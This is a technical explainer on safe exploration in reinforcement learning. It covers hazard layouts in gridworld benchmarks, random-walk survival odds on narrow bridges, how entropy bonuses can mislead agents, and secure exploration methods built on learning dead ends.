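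The smaller map has fewer holes, but it is more dangerous for an agent that knows where they are. With unlimited time, the best policy on it reaches the goal with a probability of 14/17, or about 82%. All of its failures happen in one cell with holes to the left and right, in effect a bridge one cell long. Everywhere else, the agent can aim so that no slip is fatal. On the larger map, the agent can avoid the holes entirely. It can move along the top edge to the right-hand column, which has no holes and leads down to the goal. There it can keep aiming at the wall so that it slips only up or down. This is slow, and some attempts will reach the 200-step limit, but none ends in a hole.

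Gymnasium can also generate random maps, but every map has a path from the start to the goal. Like the robot navigation maps in the previous section, these maps therefore never have the start and goal on separate islands.

### BridgeGrid and a lava cliff

UC Berkeley's *Project 3*, a programming assignment, includes a small map called BridgeGrid. The agent starts near an exit with a low reward. An exit with a high reward lies across a narrow bridge, which has a chasm with a large penalty on both sides. With the default settings, the agent's moves go wrong 20% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, so the best policy is to take the low reward and stay off the bridge. Students have to change either the noise or the discount so that crossing becomes optimal. The natural choice is to reduce the noise, since changing the discount doesn't make the agent less likely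 to fall while crossing.

A later question removes the noise and asks students to train a Q-learner on the bridge for 50 episodes. They must say whether any combination of exploration rate and learning rate gives it a better than 99% chance of learning the optimal policy, and "not possible" is an allowed answer. A learner that seldom explores at random may settle for the low reward next to the start, whereas one that moves mostly at random will seldom survive the bridge (the next section calculates the probability).

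The same assignment includes a cliff map whose layout stays fixed while the best route changes. The map has a nearby exit worth 1 point, a distant exit worth 10, and a bottom row of cells that each subtract 10 points and end the episode. Students adjust the noise, the discount and the reward per step to try to make the optimal policy go to either exit, by the short route near the cliff or the long one away from it, or avoid every exit forever. An agent that walks along the edge may simply be discounting future rewards heavily, so its route is weak evidence of how well it has learned about the hazard.

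*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a safety filter on a similar map, a slippery cliff with lava in MiniGrid, a library of grid environments. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 if it slips into the lava. The experiment compares an agent without a filter to agents whose filter has a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%. In practice, the filter keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and the threshold determines that distance. With either threshold, the agent had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. The agent without a filter also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, much like Q-learning on the cliff. A one-sided cliff is a favourable test for this method because the agent has room to keep its distance. On a narrow bridge, the same minimum distance could leave it with no route.

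### An island and a moving bridge

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test grids no larger than ten cells by ten. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Two of the grids are about hazard layout.

In island navigation, a robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, which would break the robot and end the episode. The start and goal are on the same island, unlike in the example with two islands, so a safe route exists. At every step, the robot also receives its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, and this distance must stay above zero even during learning.

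If the clearance reading is 2 or more, no single move can reach the water. An agent could explore freely from such cells, go back the way it came whenever the reading dropped to 1, and never enter the water. This rule works only where the land is wide enough. In a corridor one or two cells wide, every cell touches the water, so the reading is always 1 and the agent can't use it to tell which moves are safe.

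Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times along the way. Neither algorithm could use the clearance signal as a constraint, so the result shows what happens when an agent ignores such a warning, not that the layout is hard. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs, which is reasonable for reducing noise when comparing rewards, but the worst runs matter most in a test of safety.

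The other grid, the lava world, tests whether an agent can cope when the hazards move after training. During training, the agent learns to get past a lake of lava by a bridge that is always in the same place. In the test, the bridge is one cell further up or down. Rainbow's average score on the test maps was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. These are very poor results, since an agent that stands still for the whole episode scores −100. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

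Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could look at where the lava is and react to it, or it could learn a route that stays as far as possible from the lava on the training map. The second remedy helps more when the bridge is wider. If a bridge three cells wide shifts by one cell, its old centre line is still on solid ground. The same shift on a bridge one cell wide puts the whole of the old route in the lava, and only an agent that looks at where the lava is can get across.

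These 2017 results are best read as a baseline for algorithms with no safety mechanism. The lava world also lets the agent fail any number of times in training, so it measures how well a policy transfers to a new layout, not how safely the agent explored the training layout.

### A bridge that a planner fails to find

An agent can fail at narrow passages even if it has a perfect model and no particular goal to reach. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that maximise empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its own future. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within a given number of steps, so it is much higher in the middle of a large room than in a dead end.

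One experiment placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava in a Minecraft-like block world. A narrow bridge leads to a much larger area, so the agent gains empowerment by crossing it. The agent looks ten steps ahead and has 12 possible actions at each step, which makes about 62 billion sequences. The planners could simulate at most 10,000 individual steps, so they could check only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

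In 100 runs, two of the planners moved towards the bridge less than 5% of the time. One samples action sequences at random, and the other uses UCT, a tree search that spends more of its budget on first moves that have already led to new states. Crossing the bridge takes one specific sequence of four actions, which a random sequence starts with about once in 20,000 tries. The budget covers only around 900 sequences, so the random planner has about a 4% chance of simulating a crossing. UCT does not help much, because it can favour the bridge only after a simulated sequence has crossed it.

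With the best planner, the agent's first move was towards the bridge in 52% of runs, compared with 2% for random sampling. The planner got more information from each simulated sequence by counting the states the agent passes through, trying every possible last action, and favouring moves that lead to states no other move reaches. Measuring only the first move is lenient, since the agent may not have got across.

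The agent's simulated deaths use only computing time, as in motion planning, so the example separates the difficulty of finding a bridge from the danger of crossing it. A learner without a model faces both at once because its failed attempts happen in the real environment.

### Scattered hazards in Safety Gym

Grid maps leave out steering, momentum and continuous sensor readings. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, adds these by simulating a robot on an open floor. The robot can be a point, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker, and its task can be to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. It must avoid circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The environment rearranges everything at random at the start of each episode so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

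The failure rule is much milder than on most grids. Each step of unsafe contact adds 1 to a cost, and the episode continues. In the original experiments, the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that exactly met this limit throughout a training run of 10 million steps would still have spent 250,000 of them in unsafe contact. The circles are not physical obstacles, so a robot could still reach a goal surrounded by them, though driving through them would add to its cost.

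Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some and level 2 is dense with them. Ray and colleagues compared two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with three designed to keep cost within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) computes a new penalty at every update. The table gives average results at the end of training, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's results in the same environments. Excess cost is how far the average cost per episode exceeds the limit.

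| Algorithm | Reward, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Excess cost, level 1 | Excess cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CPO | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

As the number of hazards increased, the two Lagrangian algorithms stayed close to the limit but lost about two-thirds of their relative reward. CPO kept most of its reward but went well over the limit at both levels. Its excess as a fraction of PPO's fell from 0.76 to 0.43 at level 2, but PPO incurred much more cost there, so the fall does not mean that CPO became safer in absolute terms.

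The comparison does not isolate the effect of density, because moving from level 1 to level 2 changes the number of hazards, the mixture of types and the definition of a failure. In the driving task, hitting a vase does not count as a failure at level 1 but does at level 2, which also has more vases. The box-pushing task treats pillars in the same way. The averages also include the four-legged robot, which learned to walk well without constraints but earned almost no reward under the Lagrangian algorithms.

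The layout of Safety Gym resembles the open field with more pits. Adding hazards narrows the gaps between them, but the standard levels have no long corridor that every route must use. The robots sense nearby hazard circles with a simulated laser scanner, so they mostly have to learn that the circles are dangerous and how to steer around them, rather than where they are.

These scores date from 2019 and come from three training runs per environment, using algorithms that Ray and colleagues tuned by hand. They are not a good guide to what current methods can do. The section on safety filters covers more recent results on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor that appeared in 2023.

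### Changing only the geometry

Measuring how much the layout matters requires changing the layout while keeping everything else the same. Most of these benchmarks do not allow this comparison as they stand. Cliff Walking, BridgeGrid and island navigation each have a single layout. The two built-in Frozen Lake maps differ in size, number of holes and time limit, and the Safety Gym levels differ in what counts as a failure. The trap grids of Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis, from the previous section, vary trap density alone, but the traps only delay the particle.

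Two maps in a library called MASA differ only in their lava. MASA's *Bridge Crossing* describes both as grids of 20 by 20 cells with the same start in the lower left corner, the same goal region across the top seven rows and the same probability of slipping. On one map, the lava forms a band across the grid with a gap three cells wide, which is the bridge. On the other, it is a large block that the agent can pass on either side.

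Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a safety filter on both maps. Each move had a 4% chance of going in one of the three wrong directions, about 1.3% for each, and the chance of ever entering the lava had to stay below 1%. These numbers make the width of the bridge decisive:

- **One cell wide:** each row has a 2.7% chance of a fatal slip, so a single row already breaks the limit.
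- **Two cells wide:** the agent is always next to lava on one side, and the 1.3% risk per row is still too high.
- **Three cells wide:** an agent that walks down the middle and returns there after a slip has a risk of about 0.04% per row, which is well within the limit.

On the map with the block, one lava cell seems to determine the best safe route. The direct way up the left side is two columns wide, between the outer wall and the block. An agent that stays by the wall reaches the block only if it slips twice, which has a probability of about 0.02% per row. But there is an extra lava cell at the lower left of the block. If it narrows the passage to a single column, as the description suggests, passing it carries a 1.3% risk, and the direct route is no longer allowed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the best safe route goes around the right side because going straight up is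 too risky.

With the filter, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training on both maps and eventually reached the goal almost every time. It learned much more slowly than PPO without a filter, which went straight up from the start. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the difference between the safe route and the direct one. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a high reward in all the tests, which also included other environments.

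These results have two limitations. The filter had the slip probabilities and lava positions before training started, so its agent never had to discover a hazard. The failure rule also seems to have changed since. On the map with the bridge, the straight route up from the corner runs through the lava, yet unconstrained PPO learned it immediately and collected the reward. In the version MASA now describes, touching the lava ends the episode, so this route would earn no reward.

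*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the MASA library to test a method that can run with or without known transition probabilities. When they are unknown, the method either estimates them from experience or learns the risk of each action directly. The two bridge maps would be a better test of exploration for such a method, because its agent would have to learn about the lava while near it.

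Besides width, even these two maps differ in the number of passages, one versus two, and in the length of the safe route. A cleaner experiment would keep the band of lava and the length of the route fixed and widen only the gap, from one cell to two, three and more. The tools for this exist. Frozen Lake accepts custom maps, and the environment builder in Safety Gym lets users choose the number of each kind of hazard. MASA also provides the complete table of transition probabilities for each map. An experimenter can use it to calculate the lowest possible risk at each width and subtract that from the learner's failure rate, leaving only the failures due to ignorance.

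## Why random exploration fails in a narrow corridor

The simplest way to explore is to move at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan note in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) that the most common deep reinforcement learning algorithms still explore this way. Random movement works well on an open field. In a corridor with hazards on both sides, the chance of getting through falls exponentially with the ratio of length to width, and even a small amount of randomness becomes dangerous if the corridor is long enough.

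### A random walk between two drops

Suppose a walker stands on the centre line of a long, straight strip of width w that extends indefinitely behind it, with a fatal drop along each side. The walker takes tiny steps in random directions. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a walker at distance x along the strip and y across it reaches x = L before falling.

Every direction is equally likely, so the value of p at any point is the average of its values at the surrounding points. For very small steps, this condition becomes Laplace's equation:

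$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial y^2}=0$$

At the drops, where y = 0 or y = w, the walker has failed and p is 0, while on the finishing line, where x = L, p is 1. Solving for p with these boundary values is a Dirichlet problem, and *Simulation of diffusions by means of importance sampling paradigm* (2010) uses the same formulation to compute the probabilities of rare exits from a region.

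The functions $\sin(n\pi y/w)\,e^{n\pi x/w}$, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all satisfy the equation. They are zero at both drops and fade away far behind the walker. Adding them in the proportions that make the total equal 1 on the finishing line gives

$$p(x,y)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{n=1,3,5,\dots}\frac{1}{n}\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{n\pi y}{w}\Big)\,e^{-n\pi (L-x)/w}$$

For a walker that starts on the centre line, at x = 0 and y = w/2, the first term is by far the largest:

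$$p\approx\frac{4}{\pi}\,e^{-\pi L/w}$$

The next term is less than a thousandth as large once the corridor is at least as long as it is wide.

A well-known puzzle provides a check on the formula. In 2002, Nick Trefethen asked readers of SIAM News for the probability that a particle moving at random from the centre of a 10-by-1 rectangle leaves through one of the short ends. *Self-avoiding walks in a rectangle* (Guttmann and Kennedy, 2012) gives the exact answer, about 3.84 in 10 million. The chance of leaving by one particular end, five widths away, is half that, or 1.92 in 10 million, and the formula gives the same figure.

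Lengthening the corridor by one corridor width divides the walker's chance of crossing it by $e^{\pi}$, or about 23. The table compares this with a cliff that has a drop on only one side. A walker that starts w/2 from the cliff edge and has unlimited time travels a distance L along it without falling with probability $(2/\pi)\arctan(w/2L)$, which also follows from Laplace's equation.

| Length in widths (L/w) | Drop on both sides | Drop on one side |
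|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 in 420 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 in 9,700 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 in 5.2 million | 6% |

Doubling the distance a random walker must cover beside a single drop only roughly halves its chance of success, because it can wander away from the edge and out of danger. That isn't possible between two drops, where moving away from one means moving towards the other.

The exponential arises because the walker falls so soon. On a grid, a random walker that starts in the middle of a strip w cells wide survives for about w²/2 steps on average. By then it has typically moved only about half a width along the corridor. To travel several widths, it has to survive unusually long and also drift unusually fast in one direction.

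Without hazards, a random walker can lose only time. According to *Some Estimates for Planar Random Walk and Brownian Motion*, the greatest distance a random walker reaches in n steps is rarely much more or much less than √n, so getting a distance L away, in whatever direction, takes about L² steps. On an open field, a walker gets 50 cells from its start in about 2,500 steps and never dies. In a corridor ten cells wide, it would need about 5.2 million attempts of about 50 steps each to get 50 cells along, or 260 million steps in total, and every attempt but the last would end in a fall.

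Narrowing the corridor hurts a random walker far more than a motion planner. In the plane, a motion planner needs only about four times as many samples when the clearance halves. For a random walker in a corridor three widths long, halving the width cuts the chance of getting through from 1 in 9,700 to about 1 in 120 million.

An explorer that avoids retracing its steps has better odds, but they are still poor. Guttmann and Kennedy studied the same rectangle with random paths that never cross themselves. Such a path is about 170 times as likely to leave by a short end, because it tends to run straighter. Its chance still falls exponentially, by a factor of about 7 per width instead of 23. Their calculation relies on a widely believed conjecture about these paths. It also treats each path as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to an agent that chooses one step at a time.

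### The one-cell bridge

The strip formula assumes steps much smaller than the width, which is not true of a bridge one cell wide. That case has an exact solution. Of four equally likely moves, one goes forward, one goes back and two are fatal. If f(i) is the chance of reaching the far end from cell i, then

$$f(i)=\tfrac14 f(i+1)+\tfrac14 f(i-1)$$

Trying a solution of the form $f(i)=\lambda^i$ gives $\lambda^2-4\lambda+1=0$, so λ is either 2 + √3 or 2 − √3. If the bridge extends indefinitely behind the walker, only 2 + √3 gives probabilities that stay below 1 there. Since the chance is 1 at the far end, a walker L cells away succeeds with probability

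$$(2+\sqrt3)^{-L}=(2-\sqrt3)^{L}\approx 0.268^{L}$$

For L = 10, the chance of success is about one in 524,000. The chance of ten forward moves in a row is only one in 1.05 million, so about half of the successful walks include some backtracking. Blocking retreat with a wall behind the start raises the chance of success by only about a quarter. Widening the bridge to three cells helps much more. A walker that starts in the middle then gets ten cells along about once in 1,500 attempts, roughly 360 times as often.

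Shorter bridges are difficult too. A random walker has about a 0.14% chance per episode of crossing a five-cell bridge, so the 50 episodes in the BridgeGrid exercise would give it only about a 7% chance of crossing at least once.

Bends make no difference on a bridge one cell wide, because each cell still has one way forward, one way back and two fatal sides. Calvert, Ganguly and Hammond (2021), in *Collapse and Diffusion in Harmonic Activation and Transport*, solve the same equation for a tunnel that spirals inwards. They also prove that if n obstacle cells form one connected shape, a random walker from far away has at least an $e^{-cn}$ chance, for some constant c, of first touching the shape at any given exposed cell. The innermost cell of a long tunnel is exponentially hard to reach, so a cell in any other connected shape can be harder to reach only by a constant factor in the exponent.

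These figures apply to a walker that doesn't learn from its falls. An agent that remembers which moves were fatal does far better, as the next section explains.

Exploration can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but random exploration succeeds on many benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for A actions and episodes of T steps, every algorithm has some deterministic problem on which it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2\rceil-1)$ steps. In the hard problem, only one of the $A^T$ action sequences earns a reward. They also examined 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, Procgen levels and MiniGrid. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if every later action were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

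Comparing actions by random runs takes a very large number of runs on a narrow bridge. After one step onto a ten-cell bridge, a run of random moves reaches the far end about seven times in a million. The agent would need around 140,000 runs to see one success, and far more to compare two actions reliably. If a fall carries a penalty and there is safe ground behind the agent, the results may even make retreat look better, since continuing at random almost always ends in a fall.

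### An agent that is random only some of the time

Most learners do not move at random all the time. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action it currently believes to be best with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an action at random. Suppose the agent already knows the way across a one-cell bridge. Half of its random moves are fatal, so each step kills it with probability ε/2. The probability of surviving L steps is

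$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{L}$$

With ε = 0.1 and L = 20, the chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of crossing the whole corridor is slightly lower, about 34%, because random backward moves lengthen the walk.

To have a 99% chance of surviving those 20 steps, an agent has to reduce ε to about 0.001. It then explores very slowly, taking a random action only about once every 50 crossings, and half of those actions are fatal.

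If ε stays fixed, the agent keeps falling at the same rate. At ε = 0.1, it falls in about 640 of every 1,000 episodes, however well it knows the bridge. Total falls grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the agent cannot meet even the weaker requirement that they grow more slowly than that. If ε is instead 1/k in episode k, the agent falls about 70 times in 10,000 episodes, compared with about 6,400 when ε stays at 0.1.

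Reducing ε slowly does not resolve the conflict completely. Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. On the bridge, half of the actions are steps into the drop, so an agent that satisfies this assumption can never stop stepping off. If it does stop trying those actions, the proofs no longer apply, although it may still find the best policy.

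### When the objective rewards randomness

Some algorithms go further and make randomness part of the goal. They measure it by entropy, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds entropy to the reward at each step:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

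Here H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, γ discounts later steps, and the temperature α sets the weight of the entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm of this type. The bonus keeps the agent exploring and makes it less likely to settle too early on a mediocre policy.

The bonus also changes what a state is worth. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s with future entropy included, the best achievable "soft value" of the state is

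$$V(s)=\alpha\log\int \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,da$$

A state's ordinary value depends only on its best action. Its soft value also depends on how many good actions it has, so a state with many mediocre actions can have a higher soft value than a state with a few excellent ones.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) demonstrates the problem using two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a hopeless one. In the good state, choices between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20, so only a tenth of the range is safe. In the hopeless state, every choice loses 1 point. The best plan is to enter the good state and choose a number near zero.

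With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft values of the first choice are

$$\text{good: } 0.99\,\log(0.2\,e^{1}+1.8\,e^{-20})\approx-0.603$$

$$\text{hopeless: } 0.99\,\log(2\,e^{-1})\approx-0.304$$

The hopeless branch has the higher soft value because the agent can act completely at random there without worsening its result. In the good state, it must give up most of its randomness to stay within the safe tenth. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, it settled on the hopeless branch, while PPO chose the good one. More training would not help SAC, because the hopeless branch is better under the objective it maximises.

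At other temperatures, the good state is worth about 1 + α ln 0.2 before discounting and the hopeless state −1 + α ln 2, so the hopeless state has the higher value whenever α exceeds 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. Increasing the 20-point penalty would make almost no difference, because the best maximum-entropy policy already avoids the unsafe choices in the good state. The lost randomness lowers the good state's value by about 2.3α for this one step. A corridor of ten such steps would lower the value by about 23α, ignoring discounting, compared with a route on which every action is safe.

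Zhang and colleagues prove that similar traps can be added to any decision problem. Adding suitable states can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing which policy is truly best. The proof does not show how often such traps occur in practice, so their experiments are more relevant to that question.

SAC did worse than PPO in three simulated control tasks: steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a straight line, and walking with a four-legged robot. At one moment in the vehicle task, when the vehicle was about to leave the path, SAC steered it further away. Values estimated from the same data without SAC's entropy bonus were highest for a small range of actions that steered back and braked, as PPO did. In the quadrotor task, SAC learned well when it controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it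 had to set the speeds of all four rotors.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that entropy was responsible, since SAC and PPO differ in other ways. PPO often has an entropy bonus too (*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, 2026), but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. They then modified SAC to ignore entropy in states where it greatly changed the ranking of the actions. The average score rose from −475 to −248 in the quadrotor task and from −2,004 to −1,250 in the vehicle task, though the vehicle scores varied so much that the improvement there is less certain. The same change helped soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, in both tasks. Together with the toy problem, these results are good evidence that entropy caused at least part of the failure. The experiments measured reward in simulation, so they do not show how many more crashes a maximum-entropy learner would have on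 hardware.

Adjusting the temperature automatically does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), the usual method keeps the policy's entropy close to one preset target in all situations. But an agent needs a lot of randomness on open ground and almost none on a narrow bridge. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, automatic tuning raised SAC's average score in the vehicle task but lowered it in the quadrotor task. Some designers also keep the temperature above zero, as in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), where the SAC controller for a simulated underwater robot has a minimum temperature of 0.018. Whether such a minimum matters depends on the size of the rewards and how narrow the safe choices are.

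Entropy helps where many actions are acceptable and the agent can recover from poor ones. Zhang and colleagues do not reject maximum-entropy methods for control, and SAC clearly outperformed PPO in three other tasks. In one of them, the agent had to get around a wall to reach the goal. PPO kept moving towards the wall because that earned an immediate reward, and it became less random before it had found a way around. SAC's extra randomness led it to the ends of the wall.

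Entropy can even make a policy safer where there is room to avoid the hazard. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that in a state with k safe actions, a policy that never takes a fatal action can have an entropy of at most ln k. With four possible moves, the maximum is 1.39 in the open, 1.10 at a cliff edge and 0.69 on a one-cell bridge. Rewarding entropy therefore steers the agent towards states with more safe moves. On a small cliff map, raising the temperature moved the policy's most likely route further from the drop. In two simulated control tasks, policies trained at higher temperatures also withstood stronger disturbances in testing.

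This safety depends on the size of the failure penalty. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, but the probability of a fatal action drops quickly as the loss from falling grows relative to the temperature α. To keep the risk below 1% over 20 steps of a one-cell bridge, the value of a fatal step must be about 8.3α lower than that of a step forward. Massiani and colleagues found that any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature is high enough.

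But a larger penalty does not make a narrow route more attractive. Massiani and colleagues warn that a high temperature can stop an agent from completing a task if the only path is inherently risky. In one of their tests, training a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward at higher temperatures sometimes produced a policy that stood still. Similarly, the preference for open ground that moves an agent one row back from a cliff can stop it from crossing a bridge.

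## Learning where the hazards are from failures

A random walker does badly on a narrow bridge because it repeats the same fatal moves. An agent that remembers its falls can get across after far fewer of them, provided it gets another attempt after each one.

### One fall per cell

Suppose an agent is crossing a bridge one cell wide and L cells long, and every move goes where the agent aims. After each fall, it starts again from the beginning and never repeats the fatal move. When it reaches a new cell, it already knows the way back, so it has three moves to test, one that leads forward and two that are fatal. If it tests them in random order, each fatal move has an even chance of coming before the forward one, so the agent falls 2 × ½ = 1 time per cell on average.

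A walker that remembers which moves were fatal crosses a bridge of L cells after about L falls, and never more than 2L. On a ten-cell bridge that means about ten falls and at most 20, whereas a walker without a memory needs about 524,000 attempts. In a three-dimensional tunnel, where each cell has four fatal moves, the walker with a memory falls an average of twice per cell.

If the bridge may turn at any cell without warning, the way forward is equally likely to be any of the three untested moves. The expected number of falls at each cell is then (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, and no learner can do better on average. An agent that knows the bridge is straight falls at most twice in total, because it learns the direction of the whole bridge at the first cell. On a bridge with a bend, the same inference would trap the agent by ruling out the move it needs at the corner.

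Remembering hazards does not help the agent reach the goal if no safe route exists. On the map with two islands, the agent falls into the channel at most five times, once for each hazard cell, before learning that it cannot walk to the goal.

### When the assumptions fail

This count assumes the agent gets a reset after each fall. Without one, it has to guess correctly at every cell, and its chance of crossing ten cells is 1 in 3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

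The agent must also recognise the place where it fell. If all the cells look alike to its sensors, one fatal step east rules out going east everywhere. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards in every episode, so remembering their positions from earlier episodes is useless. In a continuous world, the agent never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to decide how widely to generalise from each fall. It will keep falling if it generalises too little, but generalising too far makes it avoid the safe corridor as well.

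On slippery ground, an agent needs to estimate how likely each move is to be fatal. The small Frozen Lake map has a cell between two holes where every move can end in a hole. An agent that never repeated a fatal move would eventually give up all four moves there, including the best one.

Finally, a failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs that explode ten steps later. An agent that blames its last move before the explosion learns to avoid the wrong move. Wins can also mislead the agent, because they often come from opponents blowing themselves up.

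### The bridge effect and secure exploration

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for delayed failures. They call the combination of many dead ends and distant rewards the "bridge effect". Two of them, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), define it formally in a patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*. An environment has the bridge effect if, for every N greater than 1, an agent that moves at random is less likely to reach a positive reward within N steps than to enter a dead end. This definition does not depend on width, so the cliff-edge map would also qualify if a fall there took a few steps, even though it has a safe detour.

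Their remedy, a rule called security, limits how often the agent may take a dangerous action. If an action leads to a dead end or to immediate failure with probability at least λ, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if an action is fatal 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The agent cannot apply this rule directly, because it does not know where the dead ends are. It therefore learns the values of an auxiliary problem with the same states and moves but different rewards: −1 when an episode ends badly and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the best achievable value after taking action a in state s. Every run scores either −1 or 0, so $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can still achieve. The agent then keeps its policy under a cap:

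$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

The cap guarantees security because a bad ending can come about in three ways. The action may lead to a dead end (with probability $P_D$) or to immediate failure ($F_D$), or the agent may fail later through bad luck although it acts as well as possible ($M_D$). These probabilities add up:

$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D \ge P_D + F_D$$

If $P_D + F_D$ is at least λ, then $1 + Q_D$ is at most 1 − λ, which is the limit that security requires.

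The auxiliary problem needs to be undiscounted because the number of steps from a dead end to the crash varies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dead end 100 steps before the crash would have a value of about −0.37, and the cap would let the agent enter it up to 63% of the time. Without discounting, every dead end has a value of −1, however far it is from the crash.

The simplest version of the method is the secure random walk. The agent starts with every $Q_D$ at zero, so it initially treats every action as safe, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to $1 + Q_D$. On a bridge with reliable moves, it eventually learns to step only forwards and backwards. It then crosses without falling in about L² steps, as a random walk would if there were no hazards.

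A delay between a mistake and the resulting failure still increases the number of failures an agent needs to learn to avoid the mistake. Suppose a fall from a bridge lasts ten steps and the agent can choose among four moves at each step, none of which helps. If it updates only one step at a time, it has to try all four moves in the last state before that state counts as a dead end, then all four in the state before it, and so on. Even if each update takes full effect, the agent needs 40 falls to work back to the top and one more to mark the step off the bridge as dangerous. An agent that stored every transition, tried a new move at each step of each fall and recalculated all its values afterwards would need only four falls.

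In the bridge experiment, the goal is at the far end and any step to the side starts a fall of random length. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared the secure random walk with Q-learning under three common exploration methods: ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration (which favours actions with higher estimated values) and a method that counts how often the agent has tried each action. On bridges of 11 to 15 cells, the common methods could need millions of episodes. The secure walk learned to cross a 25-cell bridge in fewer than 3,000. That may be as many as 120 episodes per cell, far above the ideal of one fall, but the number of episodes grows much more slowly with the bridge's length. On an 11-cell bridge, the agent learned fastest when it explored securely all the time instead of sometimes following its current best guess.

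The bridge game suits the method because every move either does no harm or removes any chance of success. Fatemi and colleagues also adapted the method to deep neural networks and compared it with standard exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards.

A secure policy can still be dangerous. The cap allows the agent to take an action with a 1% risk of death up to 99% of the time, and 20 such steps give it about an 18% chance of dying. In some states, no policy can satisfy the cap. If each of four actions has a 90% risk of death, the agent may take each one at most 10% of the time. These caps add up to only 40%, but the agent has to take one of the actions. The secure random walk scales the probabilities up until they add up to 100%, so it picks each action 25% of the time and exceeds the cap.

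### Medical dead ends

An agent can also learn from failures that have already happened. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used hospital records because experimenting on patients would be unethical. They looked for treatments to avoid, since records of deaths may show that a treatment is dangerous even if they contain too little variety to identify the best one.

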